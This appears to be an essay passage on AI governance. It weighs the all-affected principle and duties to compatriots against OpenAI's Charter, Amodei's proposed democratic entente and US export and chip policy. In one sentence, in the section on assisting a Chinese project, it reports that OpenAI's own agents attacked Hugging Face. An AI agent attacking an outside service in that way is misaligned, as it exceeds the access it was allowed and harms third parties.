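The idea behind this complaint is what political theorists call the all-affected principle, that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains the principle's appeal: having a say lets people shape their lives together and reduce the risks they face, and those without one are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. Macron makes this kind of complaint when he worries that Washington could switch off the AI French companies depend on.

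In 2007, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle would require a democracy to include everyone who might be affected by any option that might come up, which means giving almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. His reason was that nobody can know whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and the decision itself depends on who is allowed to take part. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he still held that in an ideal world there would be no limit on whom a democracy includes, although there should be limits on what it may decide.

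Some theorists would give more weight to people with more at stake. Angell and Huseby discuss this option, among others, in *The All Affected Principle*. Even this would leave Americans in a minority on many decisions about AI. If a decision affected each of the roughly 345 million Americans ten times as much as each of the other 7.9 billion people, the others would still hold about 70 per cent of the weighted votes.

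The principle needs some restriction. Robert Nozick gave a counterexample in 1974. If four men propose to the same woman, her decision matters greatly to all of them, but none should get a vote on it. Similarly, a company that loses customers to OpenAI has no right to vote on OpenAI's products. The principle is more convincing when a decision exposes people to serious danger without their consent. An AI-designed disease would endanger people in every country this way, but a new version of ChatGPT usually does not.

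China also poses a practical problem because its citizens can't freely choose anyone to speak for them, so a seat for China would go to the Communist Party. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". This shows what the Chinese government thinks but little about what the population wants.

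But people can have a say without having a vote. A coalition could publish its reasons for excluding a country, take evidence from that country's scientists and exiles, and respond to it. This is much less than Goodin's principle requires, but the coalition would still learn things it doesn't know, such as which Iranian clinics depend on a service it plans to cut off.

### Do governments owe their own citizens more?

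Cosmopolitans hold that every person matters equally, whatever their citizenship. Peter Singer made the best-known argument for a demanding version of this view in 1972. He argued that you should save a child from drowning in a pond even if it muddies your clothes, and that it makes no moral difference whether the person you can help is nearby or far away. By the same reasoning, a company that can give an Ethiopian clinic a useful model at little cost should do so.

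One objection is that people can matter equally even if we owe more to some of them than to others. Parents feed their own children first without thinking other children are worth less. David Miller and other defenders of special duties to compatriots argue that citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners because they share institutions and pay for each other's schools and pensions. On this view, a US president may spend American taxes on AI training for Americans before anyone else.

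But a duty to help some people first does not permit endangering others. Parents may feed their own children first, but that doesn't entitle them to dump rubbish in the neighbours' garden. A government that raises the risk of a worldwide disaster to stay ahead therefore needs a better justification than its duty to voters. The argument from compatriots also gives little support to a company that has said its main duty is to humanity.

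In 1988, Goodin proposed reconciling the two views by comparing governments to lifeguards. Every swimmer matters equally, but more people survive if each lifeguard watches one part of the beach than if they all watch everyone. If one lifeguard leaves, the others have to look after the swimmers left behind. People whose government abuses them are like those swimmers, so they have a stronger claim on outsiders than people whose government protects them.

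A supporter of the entente could welcome this argument because it gives democracies a reason to care about repression in China. But it also gives them a duty to help people there, and they can hardly do that by leaving those people with worse medicine and fewer ways to get information.

### The Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI still had its 2018 Charter on its website in June 2026, so it is fair to compare the Charter's commitments with what the company has since said and asked for.

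| What OpenAI committed to | Does the framing fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AGI that benefits all of humanity, whether OpenAI or others achieve it | Fits | The route is left open, and it could run through democracies |
| Using its influence for the benefit of all | Strained | Lehane wanted to deny a whole country access, including its patients and students |
| Not enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Strained | A national lead concentrates power, and OpenAI has not said how much is too much |
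| A primary duty to humanity | Strained, and broken wherever one nation's interests come first | Equal concern allows different treatment, but not indifference |
| Stopping to assist a safe project that is closer to AGI | Broken, if a project's country is enough to disqualify it | The original conditions do not mention nationality |
| Being at the cutting edge of AI | Fits | But it is about OpenAI's position, not America's |
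| Helping to create a global community on AGI | Strained | OpenAI supports international standards but has treated the largest rival country as an opponent |

OpenAI's duty to humanity can be compared to a trustee's duty to several beneficiaries. Under trust law, the trustee must be impartial between them but need not give each the same. A trustee could, for example, refuse to hand money to a beneficiary whose violent husband would take it. OpenAI could defend its absence from China the same way if it believes the Chinese government would exploit its models.

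OpenAI can't use the same defence for a policy meant to make Americans richer than other people. When Lehane promised "a brighter future for all Americans", he was asking for policies that would also bring OpenAI customers and fewer rules. OpenAI had promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, but it did not explain how it had checked for one here.

### Could OpenAI assist a Chinese project?

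OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project and assist it applies only if that project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A Chinese company would first have to be ahead. That is possible, but unlikely if Chinese companies remain their usual several months behind.

A Chinese project could in principle be safety-conscious. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also finds that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety. OpenAI promised to judge individual projects rather than whole countries, so one careful laboratory would be enough. The standard also can't require a perfect safety record, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

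Values are the bigger obstacle. Engineers on a Chinese project might want to benefit everyone, but their government could order them to hand over the model. OpenAI would have to judge both the people running the project and those who could take it from them. This test is reasonable and should apply to American projects too. OpenAI might have to refuse a US government project if officials planned to use AGI for mass surveillance.

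Even if a Chinese project passed, American law would probably prevent OpenAI from keeping the whole promise. Assisting would mean sharing code, staff or models. The Commerce Department has already treated giving foreigners access to a model as an export, and it could refuse a licence. OpenAI would not need permission to stop competing, but its American rivals could continue, so the race it wanted to prevent might go on without it.

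The promise could therefore apply to a Chinese project only if the two governments had an agreement that let inspectors check the project's safety and gave some guarantee that neither government could seize the result. Lehane's 2025 proposals pointed the other way. Altman left the promise out of his April 2026 principles without giving a reason, although he pledged in them to be transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's operating principles change.

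### When would a lead serve everyone?

If leadership is only a means, then its defenders should accept whatever limits the goal places on it. At least four follow.

A coalition of democracies should share basic benefits, such as malaria drugs, without political conditions. Withholding those drugs from people in a rival country does not help democracies stay ahead in AI, so that goal can't justify it. The coalition might want to withhold such benefits as a bargaining tool, but it can bargain with chips and its strongest models instead. It should also warn outsiders about dangerous systems and share defences against them.

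A coalition that excludes a country for a purpose should be able to say when that purpose has been achieved. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, shows why a vague answer is not enough. The nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament but set no date, and they still have their weapons. Anthropic warns against calling the contest with China a race, because it has no finish line. That may be accurate, but without a finish line it is harder to know when exclusion should end. A coalition could name an event that would end it, such as a rival's acceptance of inspections.

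Whoever leads in AI has an interest in believing that their lead is good for everyone, so they need to hear from people who may disagree. Jordan Ryan, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, argues that rules are legitimate only if the people expected to follow them have helped to shape them. He thinks a coalition that claims authority because its members are democracies weakens that claim when it excludes others from its decisions. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, raises the same worry about the United States and China, since countries outside their contest could lose influence over the rules.

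Limits on the leader's power have to be in place before it gains a decisive advantage. After that, it can change its mind about sharing, and nobody may be able to stop it. The limits also have to protect foreigners, because the leader's own voters have other ways to defend themselves.

Meeting these conditions would not prove that a lead would be safe, and the danger of a race could still be reason enough to reject the strategy. But if the conditions are not met, outsiders have little reason to believe that the lead is meant to benefit them.

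### OpenAI's programme

| | OpenAI's programme | Amodei's entente | US policy since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic benefits for all | Mostly | Unclear | No commitment |
| Stated end to exclusion | No | Yes for most countries, unclear for China | No |
| Voice for outsiders | An aim | No | Mainly for China |
| Limits on the leader | Partial | The most detailed, but mainly domestic | Weak for foreigners |

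OpenAI does best on basic benefits. Its free chatbot reaches people in most countries, democratic or not, and Altman and Pachocki want everyone on Earth to have a personal AGI. But OpenAI has not said what would have to change before people in the eight countries missing from its list could use its services. The answer may depend partly on sanctions and on governments that block ChatGPT, and OpenAI could say which countries these obstacles affect.

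Altman and Pachocki also hope for a future in which many countries "build, benefit, and hold power". OpenAI for Countries doesn't give them that power, because OpenAI still decides which models each partner gets. In its June 2026 agenda, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider international bodies to coordinate on frontier risks. If such a body included countries without leading AI companies and could overrule OpenAI, the programme would come much closer to the Charter. For now the programme's aims are compatible with the all-humanity pledge, but partners have to trust OpenAI to carry them out.

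### Amodei's entente

The June 2026 version of the entente offers the clearest path to membership, since any country that meets the coalition's standards can join. But Amodei leaves open whether China's current government could meet them without becoming a different kind of government.

The main conflict is over who receives AI's basic benefits. Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive" to be outside the coalition, and he writes about spreading AI's economic gains within it. He also mentions bringing benefits to developing countries, without saying whether they would have to join. In 2025 he said he did not want to deny China AI's benefits in science and medicine. Writing that exception into the plan and extending it to everyone would remove much of the conflict with what he says people owe every human being. The coalition would still have chips and military protection to offer its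 members.

Amodei's limits on the leader go further than OpenAI's or Washington's. He believes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of AI. According to The Decoder's summary, the main demand of his January essay is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Applied to foreign policy, this rule could also protect people outside the coalition, for instance by ruling out AI-run propaganda in other countries' elections. But most of his specific proposals protect people inside it.

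The plan gives outsiders no role in writing the standards. In an interview with KNBA, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described the resulting problem from Beijing's point of view. If the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could answer by giving non-members a formal role in setting the safety rules, where everyone's interests overlap most, while the coalition controls its own chips. With that change and unconditional basic benefits, his plan could count as a way to benefit everyone. As written, it also partly narrows the group that AI is meant to serve.

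### US policy

Trump's government rarely claims that American dominance is a means to benefit the world, so its policy is hard to defend on those grounds. Its stated aims are mostly American security and prosperity. It has not said when the chip controls on China would end. Trump has suggested that China could buy Blackwell chips once they are out of date, which would preserve the American lead. In September he described efforts to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

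China can raise its concerns with Washington through the new dialogue because it is powerful enough to matter there. Kenya has no such dialogue, and the American delegation in India rejected global governance of AI altogether. Courts and elections limit the president's power at home, but they did not stop him from cutting off every foreign user's access to Fable.

Unlike OpenAI, the US government never promised that its main duty was to humanity, and it has a legitimate reason to put its citizens first. The charge of contradiction is therefore weaker against it than against the company. But under Biden it agreed at Bletchley that AI should be "for the good of all", and Trump's delegation endorsed the declaration in India. Its policy is narrower than those commitments.

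Biden's 2024 memorandum at least named "worldwide benefits" as a goal, so other countries could ask how American leadership was serving it. A future president could quickly restore that goal, but countries that lost Fable would probably want a treaty or a law, which the next president could not cancel as easily.
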